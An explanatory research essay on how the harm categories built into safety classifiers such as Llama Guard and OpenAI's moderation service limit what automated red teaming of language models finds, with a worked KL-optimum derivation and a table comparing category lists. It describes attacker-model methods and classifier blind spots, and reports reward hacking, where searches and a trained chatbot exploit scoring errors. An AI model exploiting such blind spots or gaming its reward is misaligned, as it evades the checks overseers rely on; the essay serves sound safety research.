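# How the harm taxonomy inside a safety classifier limits what automated red teaming finds

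## How category lists, safety classifiers and automated red teaming fit together

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find where it fails. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes it as adopting "an adversarial mindset" to identify weaknesses. A language model, the kind of program that runs inside chatbots, writes text in reply to a prompt. To red team one, a tester writes a prompt that might draw out a harmful reply and notes whether the reply was harmful.

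People can do red teaming by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from one such effort at the AI company Anthropic. In automated red teaming, a second language model writes the prompts and can produce hundreds of thousands of them. No team can read that many replies, so a third model, the safety classifier, gives each one a label or a score for how harmful it is. The classifier's makers have to decide what counts as harm, usually with a harm taxonomy, which is a list of defined categories such as violence or self-harm.

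The search therefore records only replies that the classifier flags as harmful, so it may miss replies that cause a kind of harm that isn't on the category list.

### The lists and the classifiers built on them

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) divides the writing of a taxonomy into two jobs, listing the risks that become the classifier's classes and writing guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable text within each category. A usable taxonomy needs both, because a category's name leaves much of its scope unclear. "Sexual content", for example, might or might not include a sex-education leaflet, and OpenAI had to explicitly exclude sex education from its own definition of the category.

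There is no standard list of harm categories. Inan and colleagues call theirs a sample and don't claim it is complete. Companies write lists to suit their products. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), from the game platform Roblox, uses 25 categories. Two of them, soliciting donations and paid random items, would hardly matter to the maker of a coding assistant. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) trains small, fast classifiers on a taxonomy of 996 labels. Three older and better-known classifiers matter most for what follows.

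Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a comment between 0 and 1 on each attribute that the caller requests. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9 for toxicity. Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition suits the service's purpose of helping publishers and platforms moderate their comment sections. It suits a chatbot less well, because polite instructions for poisoning someone would not make anyone leave a discussion. Jigsaw is closing the service, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day.

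OpenAI's moderation service takes text, images or both. It returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes or no and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI offered developers the current model, which is built on GPT-4o, for their own moderation systems. OpenAI advises those developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. An automated red-teaming loop, however, acts on each score immediately, thousands of times, without human review.

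Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model, which is a language model retrained to screen another model's prompts and responses. Unlike Perspective and OpenAI's service, it takes the taxonomy as part of its input. The caller supplies a numbered list of categories and a conversation, and the model writes either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents this for Llama Guard 4. Callers can also get a numerical score from the probability that the model assigned to "unsafe" as its first word. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how to convert that score to a verdict using a threshold.

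Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to judge text only by the categories supplied in its prompt. For part of the training data, they deleted from the prompt every category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". A reply that encouraged violence was thus labelled safe when violence was not on the list. This training helps companies that want to switch a category off, but it is also at least part of the reason the classifier doesn't flag unlisted harms, which limits its use in searching for unknown ones.

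*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) names all three as models that could judge whether an attack has worked. They were already available, though nobody built them to steer an attack. A safety classifier that judges attacks in this way is the scoring classifier of the run.

### One round of the loop

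The loop dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets, and the researchers hoped to catch such oversights before release. An attacker model writes a test question, *x*, and the target model replies with *y*. A classifier, *r*(*x*, *y*), then predicts whether the reply is harmful.

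"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher with different instructions as the attacker. The classifier, a much smaller version of Gopher, learned to recognise offensive remarks from dialogues in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The paper also considered Perspective but found it inaccurate for this purpose because it ignored the earlier conversation.

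The attacker generated its first half a million questions from a bare instruction to list questions one might ask someone. The classifier labelled the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) offensive. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, giving each question a reward that rose with the classifier's score. Training adjusted the attacker's parameters to make highly rewarded questions more likely. In the setting that favoured reward most strongly, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept asking one hypothetical that had worked.

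*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) runs the same loop with newer parts. Suppose the attacker writes a prompt and the target complies when it should have refused. Llama Guard 2 takes the prompt and the reply and returns a probability of harm, perhaps 0.8, which is the attacker's reward. Anything above 0.5 counts as a success. The program saves prompts that score high enough so that the target's developers can later train it to refuse them, and the attacker's next update makes similar prompts more likely. If Llama Guard 2 had returned 0.1, the prompt would have received almost no reward and the attacker would have shifted toward other kinds of prompts, regardless of what the reply contained.

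Perez and colleagues gave an early demonstration of what such a loop misses, though they did not emphasize it. They rechecked the replies to the same half-million questions with a detector that looked for 13 consecutive words copied from the target's training data. It found 1,709 replies that leaked such text. An offensiveness classifier would not be expected to flag these replies, one of which was a verse by Emily Dickinson. For phone numbers, email addresses and US Social Security numbers, the team wrote new starting instructions and new pattern-matching rules. Of 100,000 replies to questions about phone numbers, 3,206 contained one, and some were the real numbers of hospitals, helplines and private people. In every case, somebody had to think of the harm before writing a detector for it.

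They also warned that a flawed classifier can miss entire failure modes, and suggested lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful, even though this would cause more false alarms. A lower threshold should help catch offensive replies that score a little too low. It would do little to catch the leaked text, because how offensive a reply is isn't particularly related to whether it was copied.

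### Where the category list enters

A taxonomy most obviously enters an automated red teaming pipeline through the reward, but it can also enter at three other points. A pipeline that doesn't use the taxonomy at one point can still be limited by it at another.

Many pipelines begin with a set of attack goals, often drawn from the category list. To get adversarial prompts for training a guard model, Nandwana and colleagues gave a language model Roblox's policy document and had it generate attacks from the categories and definitions. Prompts made this way should cover the policy well, but cover anything outside it only by accident. Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, choose the goals in a separate step from generating the attacks. They take goals from a language model's suggestions or from an existing collection of people's attempts to get harmful answers. These goals depend less on any one classifier's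 list, but they are still limited to what those people tried or the model suggested.

In the same system, the list also affects the reward. When the aim is unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues take half the reward from a grader that checks whether the attack achieved its specific goal and half from OpenAI's moderation service. An attack that achieves a goal outside the list's 13 categories can therefore expect little more than the grader's half.

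A rule, usually a classifier with a cut-off, then decides which attempts count as successes, and the attack success rate is the share that do. The choice of classifier can change this rate a lot, even when the list of harms stays the same. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specified harmful behaviours, with four tries at each prompt. The classifier that came with that set of behaviours marked 8 prompts as successful, while Llama Guard, with the same behaviours as its categories, marked 66.

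Finally, the list can be used to measure variety. To show that an earlier method kept producing the same kind of attack, Yun and colleagues printed sample prompts with the category Llama Guard 2 assigned to each. The earlier method's samples all fell under privacy, while those from their own method fell under violent crimes, privacy and hate. Such labels work well for spotting a search that is stuck in one category, but they miss harms that have no category and don't distinguish between harms that share one. Perez and colleagues measured variety by how much the wording of the questions overlapped, which requires no list but doesn't show how many kinds of harm the questions elicited.

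### Rainbow Teaming and the full grid

Samvelyan and colleagues built the category list into the search. Their method, Rainbow Teaming, keeps an archive of prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles (role play, slang and so on), with one prompt per cell. A language model writes the first prompts for each risk category. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompt has a low Llama Guard score. A language model rewrites the stored prompt to suit the cell's risk category, then its style. If the new wording differs enough from the original, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

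The method is very effective by its own measure of success. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small, safety-trained chat model from Meta, the archive held 100 prompts, and GPT-4 rated about 92% of them successful.

Six of Rainbow Teaming's ten risk categories come from Llama Guard's original list, and Samvelyan and colleagues added four more, including fraud and terrorism. None of the ten covers privacy, defamation, copyright or false information on how to vote. If two models behaved identically on the ten categories, but one also recited private people's addresses to anyone who asked, Rainbow Teaming could fill all hundred cells of its grid for both, and the two grids might look the same. A full grid is evidence only about the hundred combinations chosen in advance. Users can add a row, but only for a harm they have already thought of. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed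 categories as a limitation and would like future versions to discover new ones automatically.

The judge's instructions name no risk categories. It picks whichever of two answers is more unethical, illegal or dangerous, so an answer that did harm in an unforeseen way could win a cell. The evaluators would be unlikely to count that answer as a success, however. Llama Guard, as Samvelyan and colleagues use it for evaluation, records a success only when the answer violates the category of its own cell. They describe their other evaluator, GPT-4, as judging safety independently of the risk categories, yet the prompt they gave it defines "unsafe" by naming the same ten topics. The human raters, four of the researchers themselves, also followed Llama Guard's taxonomy. On a sample of 100 replies, the raters agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard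 78% of the time. These figures suggest that the raters and evaluators applied the list fairly consistently, but they provide no evidence about harms outside it.

### Three ways a harmful reply can score as harmless

A blind spot is any set of harmful outputs that the scoring classifier rates as harmless. It can have three causes, each of which needs a different fix. An invented reply illustrates each cause.

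Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a private citizen, and it replies in a friendly tone with her home address and a summary of her medical history. OpenAI's moderation service has a taxonomy gap here because none of its 13 categories concerns privacy. Even a classifier that applied all 13 perfectly would let the reply through.

Suppose that a week before a vote, the chatbot falsely claims that a political party has pledged to abolish pensions. Llama Guard 4 has an Elections category, but Meta defines it as false information about electoral systems and processes, such as the time and place of voting. An invented pledge falls outside that definition. The Defamation category doesn't cover it either, because that category applies only to statements about real, living people. This is a definition gap, where a relevant category exists but its definition excludes the harm.

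A classifier can miss a harm that its category list covers. Suppose the chatbot drafts a message to somebody's former partner that mentions where she parks her car and remarks that accidents happen. OpenAI's category for threatening harassment plainly covers this message, so a score of 0.1 would be an error by the classifier, not a gap in the list. Such an error is plausible, since OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives the classifier's accuracy as 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.950 for sexual content, on a measure where 1 is perfect (the area under the precision-recall curve).

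Classifiers can also flag harmless text. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, the automatic evaluator classified every prompt in the archive as malicious, while human experts put the share at 80% to 94%, depending on the target. An ordinary user occasionally triggers such mistakes, but a search that is rewarded for them will favor prompts that trigger them. Samvelyan and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed the judge and used only Llama Guard's score to decide which prompt kept a cell. Compared with using the judge, the success rate was higher according to Llama Guard but lower according to GPT-4. They interpreted this as reward hacking, in which the search exploits the classifier's mistakes instead of eliciting real harm.

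To tell the causes apart, a careful person can check the reply against the written definitions. If the reply violates one and the classifier passed it, the classifier erred. If it violates none, the taxonomy is at fault, and the next step is to check whether any category was meant to cover the subject. That can be unclear when the list has a catch-all. Llama Guard's original list had a category for criminal plans that fit nowhere else, so people may reasonably disagree about whether a given harm has a category.

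More training data or a better model can reduce a classifier's errors but not the gaps in its category list, because a model that applies the existing definitions more faithfully will pass the friendly reply with the home address more reliably. To fill a gap, users of Llama Guard can rewrite the list in the prompt and test whether the model follows it. Perspective and OpenAI's service have fixed categories, so anyone who scores attacks with them needs a second detector to cover what they omit.

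## Theory: what a search can find when a classifier defines success

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model to write prompts that earn high scores. A short calculation shows which prompts a perfectly trained attacker would write and how many of them would elicit a harm that the scoring classifier doesn't recognise. Real training is never perfect, so the calculation describes the goal of training rather than the outcome of any particular run.

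### The objective and its optimum

The usual objective sets the classifier's score against a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, both start from it, as do Yun and colleagues. Training looks for the attacker that maximises

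```
J(p) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)
```

Here x is a prompt, and p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes it. The target model may answer the same prompt in several ways, so r(x) is the classifier's average score, between 0 and 1, over the target's replies to x. E[r(x)] is the average of r(x) over all the prompts the attacker writes.

The second term compares the attacker with a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before training, which writes x with probability p_ref(x). KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

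```
KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ p(x) · log[ p(x) / p_ref(x) ]
```

The sum runs over all possible prompts. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the attacker favours prompts that the reference model rarely writes. The positive number β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best possible attacker would write only the highest-scoring prompt.

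Finding the best p takes a few lines, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in full. Put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of −β:

```
J(p) = Σ p(x) · { r(x) − β · log[ p(x) / p_ref(x) ] }
     = −β · Σ p(x) · log{ p(x) / [ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ] }
```

The quantity in square brackets on the last line isn't a probability, because its values don't add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution:

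```
p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z
```

Replacing the bracket with Z · p*(x) turns the objective into

```
J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)
```

The first term does not depend on the attacker. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. The ideal attacker generates each prompt x with probability proportional to p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

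Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The reference model provides the prior, the classifier's score provides the evidence, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets. If the classifier gives an unlisted harm the same score as small talk, the score provides no evidence to distinguish them.

Dividing the optimum for one prompt, a, by the optimum for another, b, makes this exact. Z cancels, leaving

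```
p*(a) / p*(b) = [ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ] · exp{ [r(a) − r(b)] / β }
```

When the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the prompts keep the relative frequency they had under the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this holds for any value of β. If the reference model writes 98 prompts that elicit harmless answers for every one that elicits an unlisted harm, and all of them score the same, the ideal attacker will keep that ratio. Something similar happens during training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, under idealised conditions, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged.

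### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of the reference model's prompts elicit a listed harm, 1% elicit an unlisted harm, and 98% elicit nothing harmful. The classifier gives the first group a score of 0.9 and the other two 0.05.

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.9/0.1), or about 8,103, for the listed harm and exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65, for everything else. Multiplying each group's original share by its multiplier gives 81.03 for the listed harm, 0.0165 for the unlisted harm and 1.616 for the harmless prompts. These sum to a Z of about 82.66, and dividing each by Z gives the new shares. The same steps with β at 0.2 give a smaller shift toward the listed harm.

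| What the prompt elicits | Score | Reference model | Optimum, β = 0.2 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed harm | 0.9 | 1% | 41.5% | 98% |
| Unlisted harm | 0.05 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Nothing harmful | 0.05 | 98% | 58% | 2% |

In a run of 100,000 prompts, the untrained reference model would elicit the unlisted harm about 1,000 times, and the attacker trained with β at 0.1 would elicit it about 20 times. Prompts that elicit the listed harm would rise from 1,000 to 98,000, so the training would be extremely successful by its own measure. With β at 0.2, the attacker would still elicit the unlisted harm about 590 times, but more than half of its prompts would produce harmless answers.

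The loss doesn't come from any penalty on the unlisted harm. Listed harms take up the space, and everything else shrinks together.

Both values of β in the table favor high-scoring prompts only mildly. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value in language model training. At that setting, a prompt that scores 0.1 more than another equally common prompt becomes more than 10^43 times as likely. The search would then almost never produce a listed harm that scores 0.8 when another scores 0.9, and it would have practically no chance of producing an unlisted harm. Real runs are unlikely to get that close to the optimum, but they still tend to repeat themselves. Hong and colleagues observe that once training has found a few effective prompts, it reinforces those and overlooks others that would work equally well.

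### Where the premises can fail

The unlisted harm may score higher than small talk, contrary to what the example assumes, because harms overlap in subject and vocabulary. A classifier can respond to a threatening tone or a mention of drugs even when no category strictly applies. Suppose the unlisted harm scored 0.3. With β at 0.1, its share would be 0.24%, which is twelve times its share in the original example but only a quarter of the unguided rate. With β at 0.2, its share would be about 2%, twice the unguided rate. A mild search can therefore make some unlisted harms easier to find if the classifier gives them intermediate scores. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, though, none of those replies would count as a success, and someone would have to read the failures to notice them.

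What a search finds also depends on how a team turns scores into rewards. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, give a conversation a reward of 1 if any reply in it scores above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A reply that scores 0.3 therefore adds no more reward than small talk, and the premise of equal rewards holds by design. Lee and colleagues instead reward the logarithm of the score, which magnifies differences between low scores. An increase from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the reward as much as an increase from 0.1 to 0.5. This would help the search find an unlisted harm that scores slightly above ordinary text, but make it harder to find one that scores slightly below, as a leaked address in a courteous reply might.

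The formula also assumes that training can change each prompt's probability separately. This isn't true of an attacker model, because the same parameters produce all its prompts. Training it to produce prompts about stalking may also make it produce more prompts about private people in general, and some of those may elicit a privacy harm that isn't on the list. A single reply can also contain both a listed and an unlisted harm, in which case a search for the first also finds the second. I expect this spillover to be common between closely related subjects and rare between distant ones. For example, training an attacker to elicit insults probably won't lead it to elicit false medical advice.

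Training may also fall short of the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish failures caused by a wrong target distribution from failures to approximate the target well. Much research on automated red teaming addresses poor approximation. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), for example, addresses attackers that collapse onto a few prompts, a problem that noisy rewards make worse. When the taxonomy omits a harm, the target distribution itself is wrong, so approximating it better doesn't help. To reduce repetition, GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that every output above a chosen threshold becomes equally likely at the optimum, but they leave rewards below the threshold unchanged. In red teaming, this would spread the attacker more evenly over listed harms, while an unlisted harm that scores 0.05 would keep that score.

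**Novelty bonuses** address the problem more directly. Hong and colleagues add a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning, so prompts that the attacker keeps repeating receive less reward. Suppose that in the example, with β at 0.1, repetition has cut the total reward for listed-harm prompts from 0.9 to 0.5 relative to the rest. At the optimum for those rewards, the unlisted harm's share is 0.53%, about 26 times its share without the bonus.

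That gain is limited because the bonus depends on the prompt and not on whether the reply is harmful, so it raises the 98 harmless prompts along with the one that elicits the unlisted harm. Even if the attacker abandoned listed harms, only one prompt in 99 would elicit the unlisted harm, unless such prompts happened to be worded more unusually than harmless ones. Hong and colleagues also add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and so favours prompts that the reference model rarely writes, again whether or not they elicit harm. They still count successes by whether the classifier's score passes a threshold, so a novelty bonus can help the search reach an unlisted harm without the result being recorded as a success.

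In the method of Yun and colleagues, the program periodically retrains the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then resets the attacker to the reference model. This lowers the rewards already exploited and pushes attackers into more of the classifier's categories, but it creates no reward for harms outside them. If retraining succeeded completely in the example, the listed harm's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.05. All scores would then be equal, so the optimum would be the reference model, and the unlisted harm would return to 1%. At best, then, retraining returns the search for unlisted harms to unguided sampling. It could do worse, since a target that has learned to refuse more may refuse some of the prompts that would have exposed an unlisted harm.

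A team can still change the reference model or the reward. Instructing the attacker to ask about a neglected subject raises p_ref for those prompts, but the team needs a detector to count the harmful responses. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) changes the reward by training attackers on more than a content-safety classifier's verdict.

### Reward hacking, the opposite error

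A classifier gives low scores to harmful replies in its blind spots. It can also give high scores to harmless replies, and a search that exploits this error is reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that raises the measured reward while lowering the true preference that the reward stands for.

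The exponential in the optimum makes false alarms a larger share of the ideal attacker's output and blind spots a smaller share. If the earlier example also included one prompt in a thousand whose reply is harmless but scores 0.99 by mistake, then with β at 0.1 such prompts would make up 19% of the ideal attacker's output and about a fifth of its recorded successes. A classifier that makes this mistake once in a thousand replies might look excellent on an ordinary test set.

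This happened during the development of Rainbow Teaming, the grid-based search described earlier. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems that exploited their objectives, Mikayel Samvelyan recalls that the first version kept whichever prompts the classifier rated most likely to have produced an unsafe reply. Repeated rewriting made the prompts so unlike normal text that they confused both the target and the classifier, which began to mark safe replies as unsafe. The archive filled with useless prompts. The team switched to a judge that compares two replies and found it harder to fool.

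Hong and colleagues may have met the same problem without saying so. They report 196 prompts that elicited toxic replies from a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model and print four of the replies. In one, the model declines to discuss playing college football because it is "not a valid or safe sport", and the classifier puts the probability of toxicity at 51%. In another, the model tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier's figure is 94%. Both replies are strange, but few people would call them toxic. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer case, in which a classifier meant to detect falsehoods rewarded toxic nonsense.

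The mistakes behind such scores can have little to do with a text's content. Perez and colleagues found that their classifier flagged the attacker's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In its training dialogues, people trying to provoke a chatbot had written the odd-numbered turns, so the classifier had learned to associate those turns with offensive language. Adding "Hello" to the start of the conversation moved each question to an even-numbered turn and cut the questions' flag rate by a factor of 3.5.

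A larger β reduces reward hacking, because the reference model would rarely write many of the prompts that fool a classifier. Lee and colleagues warn that weighting the toxicity score too heavily would probably lead their attacker to exploit spuriously high classifier scores. A divergence penalty doesn't fully prevent reward hacking, however. When Beigi and colleagues trained a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, it accepted users' mistaken objections 67.6% of the time. Adding the penalty lowered that rate to 53.8%, still far above the 34.1% measured before reinforcement learning.

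*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that training can, in theory, push a reward arbitrarily high without making the output any more useful than the original model's, even with the penalty in place. This can happen when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A score between 0 and 1 prevents this extreme, since no error can exceed 1, but it still allows spurious successes, like the one in five in the example above.

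False alarms are saved as successes, so a person who checks a run by reading a sample of its successes will probably notice them. Finding blind spots requires reading the replies that the program scored as harmless, which it usually discards.

### Whether a filter would do instead

Casper and colleagues argue that red teaming adds little when failures are easy to classify in advance, because a developer could use the same classifier to filter the model's training data or its replies. They compare the usual search to finding a needle in a haystack, and say that real red teaming is often more like looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles".

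Their argument is hard to dispute when the scoring classifier is also the product's filter. If a company scores attacks with Llama Guard and also uses it, at the same threshold, to filter its chatbot's replies, the filter would block every reply that the search recorded as a success. The harmful replies that reached users would be the ones the classifier missed, which the search was not rewarded for finding.

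Hong and colleagues object that filtering takes a lot of computation, because the product may have to generate several replies before one passes, and perhaps none will. They would rather test the model and fine-tune it before release. This objection is weak on its own, because a product can show a fixed refusal instead of trying again. Computation matters more in choosing the judge, because one that is too slow to check every live reply can still score a test run. The search then does find failures that the deployed filter would miss.

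The search tests the target model as well as the system around it. A filter doesn't make the model less willing to comply, so anyone who runs the model without the filter, or disguises the reply to get past it, still gets the harmful content in full. The search shows which prompts overcome the model's own refusals, and developers can train the model on them. Lee and colleagues did this and found that the retrained models also resisted attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods, without losing ability on other tasks. A toxicity classifier defined harm in those experiments, so the gain in robustness applies to the harms that such a classifier can recognise.

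Casper and colleagues are therefore right that a classifier-guided search is a poor way to discover new kinds of harm, but they are too dismissive of its value for improving robustness. It can show how easily a model can be made to produce the kinds of harm its developers have already defined, and it can help them fix that. To find other kinds, Casper and colleagues propose that people read a varied sample of the model's output and decide what counts as a failure before any search begins.

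## What the published category lists include and leave out

The published lists range from four categories to nearly three thousand. The short ones matter most for red teaming, because researchers usually score attacks with classifiers built on them. These short lists were designed for different purposes, such as moderating comment sections or keeping a chatbot from helping criminals, so a harm central to one can be missing from another.

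### What is on each list

Perspective scores a comment on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The toxicity score is meant for rude or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models, sometimes in red teaming. They doubt that toxic text reliably drives readers away, because an experiment that removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The people who labelled Perspective's training data could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it might drive people away, whereas the public definition requires both.

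Jigsaw defines each of the other five attributes in one sentence and doesn't explain how they relate to toxicity or whether the set is meant to be complete. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. If a chatbot's answer opens politely and becomes abusive in its third paragraph, Perspective may therefore score only the polite opening.

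OpenAI's 13 categories cover six subjects: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The remaining categories are worse or more specific forms of these, such as threats, graphic detail or sexual content involving minors. No category covers false information or bad advice as such. OpenAI applies seven of the 13 only to text. If a caller sends an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for those seven, so a program that red teams an image generator could mistake an unmeasured harm for a harmless result.

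Meta has changed Llama Guard's list several times. Stepanov and Smechov count six categories in the original version. Inan and colleagues name them as violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, regulated substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Llama Guard 2 has 11 categories, according to Featherless' *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*. The larger text version of Llama Guard 3 has 14. The smaller one has 13, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, because it lacks the code interpreter abuse category. Readers can't tell which list of harms a paper used if it reports scoring its attacks with "Llama Guard" but doesn't give the version and size.

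Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, defines Llama Guard 4's 14 categories. Six concern crimes, weapons or attacks on computers: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons and code interpreter abuse. The other eight are defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content and elections. The list leaves out ordinary rudeness. A reply that mocks a user's looks would probably score high on Perspective's insult attribute but would fit none of the 14 definitions.

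Meta took most of the list from MLCommons, whose working group includes companies, academics and civil society organisations. The MLCommons benchmark AILuminate 1.0 grades chatbots on 12 hazards. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) lists these hazards under the same codes Meta uses. The 12 hazards do not include elections, and Meta added code interpreter abuse itself.

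Google's ShieldGemma has only four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. It estimates the probability that a text violates a written policy, one policy at a time.

NVIDIA's list is the most interesting of the shorter ones because part of it came from people reading conversations. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, began with 12 core categories, among them violence, threats, profanity, privacy, weapons and criminal planning. When none of the 12 fitted, annotators chose "Other" and then either picked from a set of further harms or described the hazard in their own words. The team sorted these notes into nine more categories:

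- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorized advice
- politics, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decisions
- malware
- manipulation

Adding the nine categories to the guard model's prompt also improved its safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the test set, which contained phishing, malware and unauthorized advice, all missing from the core list. This is fairly direct evidence that a classifier detects less harmful content when a category is missing, and that adding the category recovers some of those detections. NVIDIA includes the list in the system prompt it uses to train its own guard model, according to its *Model Overview*.

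Ghosh and colleagues selected the 12 core categories for their overlap with the lists of OpenAI, Perspective, Llama Guard and MLCommons, partly to make evaluation simpler. Borrowing categories this way also copies the gaps in the original lists. A team that adds a second classifier to catch what the first one misses may gain little if both classifiers' lists come from the same source.

### Eight harms on five lists

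The table below compares five lists on eight harms. "Covered" means a category includes the harm in general, "partly" means it includes only some forms, and "absent" means no category addresses it. The entries for Aegis 2.0 are based on its category names. ShieldGemma has no column because callers can supply the wording of the policy it checks.

| Harm | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | AILuminate 1.0 | Llama Guard 4 | Aegis 2.0 |
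|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (voting procedures) | Covered |
| Gambling facilitation | Absent | Partly (if illegal) | Partly (if illegal) | Partly (if illegal) | Partly (if illegal) |
| Dangerous medical advice | Absent | Partly (self-harm) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Encouragement of delusions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (manipulation, conspiracy) |
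| Emotional dependence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (manipulation) |
| Defamation | Partly (if abusive) | Partly (if abusive) | Covered | Covered | Partly (if abusive) |
| Cyberattack help | Absent | Partly (instructions) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harmful actions by software agents, such as deleting files without permission | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (code interpreters) | Absent |

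An entry of "covered" means that the written definition includes the harm, but the classifier may still miss it. In Meta's in-house test, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of the English replies that violated its categories and wrongly flagged 11% of those that didn't. In seven other languages, it flagged 43% of the violating replies.

Several entries could reasonably be classified differently. The one for **dangerous medical advice** under Llama Guard 4 depends on which of Meta's two definitions is used. The full policy text that Meta offers for the model's prompt rules out "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice" and doesn't mention danger. Under that wording, giving the correct dose of a painkiller and giving a lethal one are both violations, but a casual assurance that it's fine to drive after taking sleeping pills may not count as specialized. The model card's definition also includes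 replies that "indicate dangerous activities or objects are safe", which would cover that assurance.

The first wording could mislead a search, because an attacker model could earn its reward by eliciting sound medical advice. The report would then show a high success rate for the category even if none of the replies were dangerous. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues widened this category in their list to include harmful advice that falls outside AILuminate's version. OpenAI's list covers medical advice only under self-harm, which includes eating disorders, so it would include encouragement to starve oneself but not advice to take the wrong dose of insulin.

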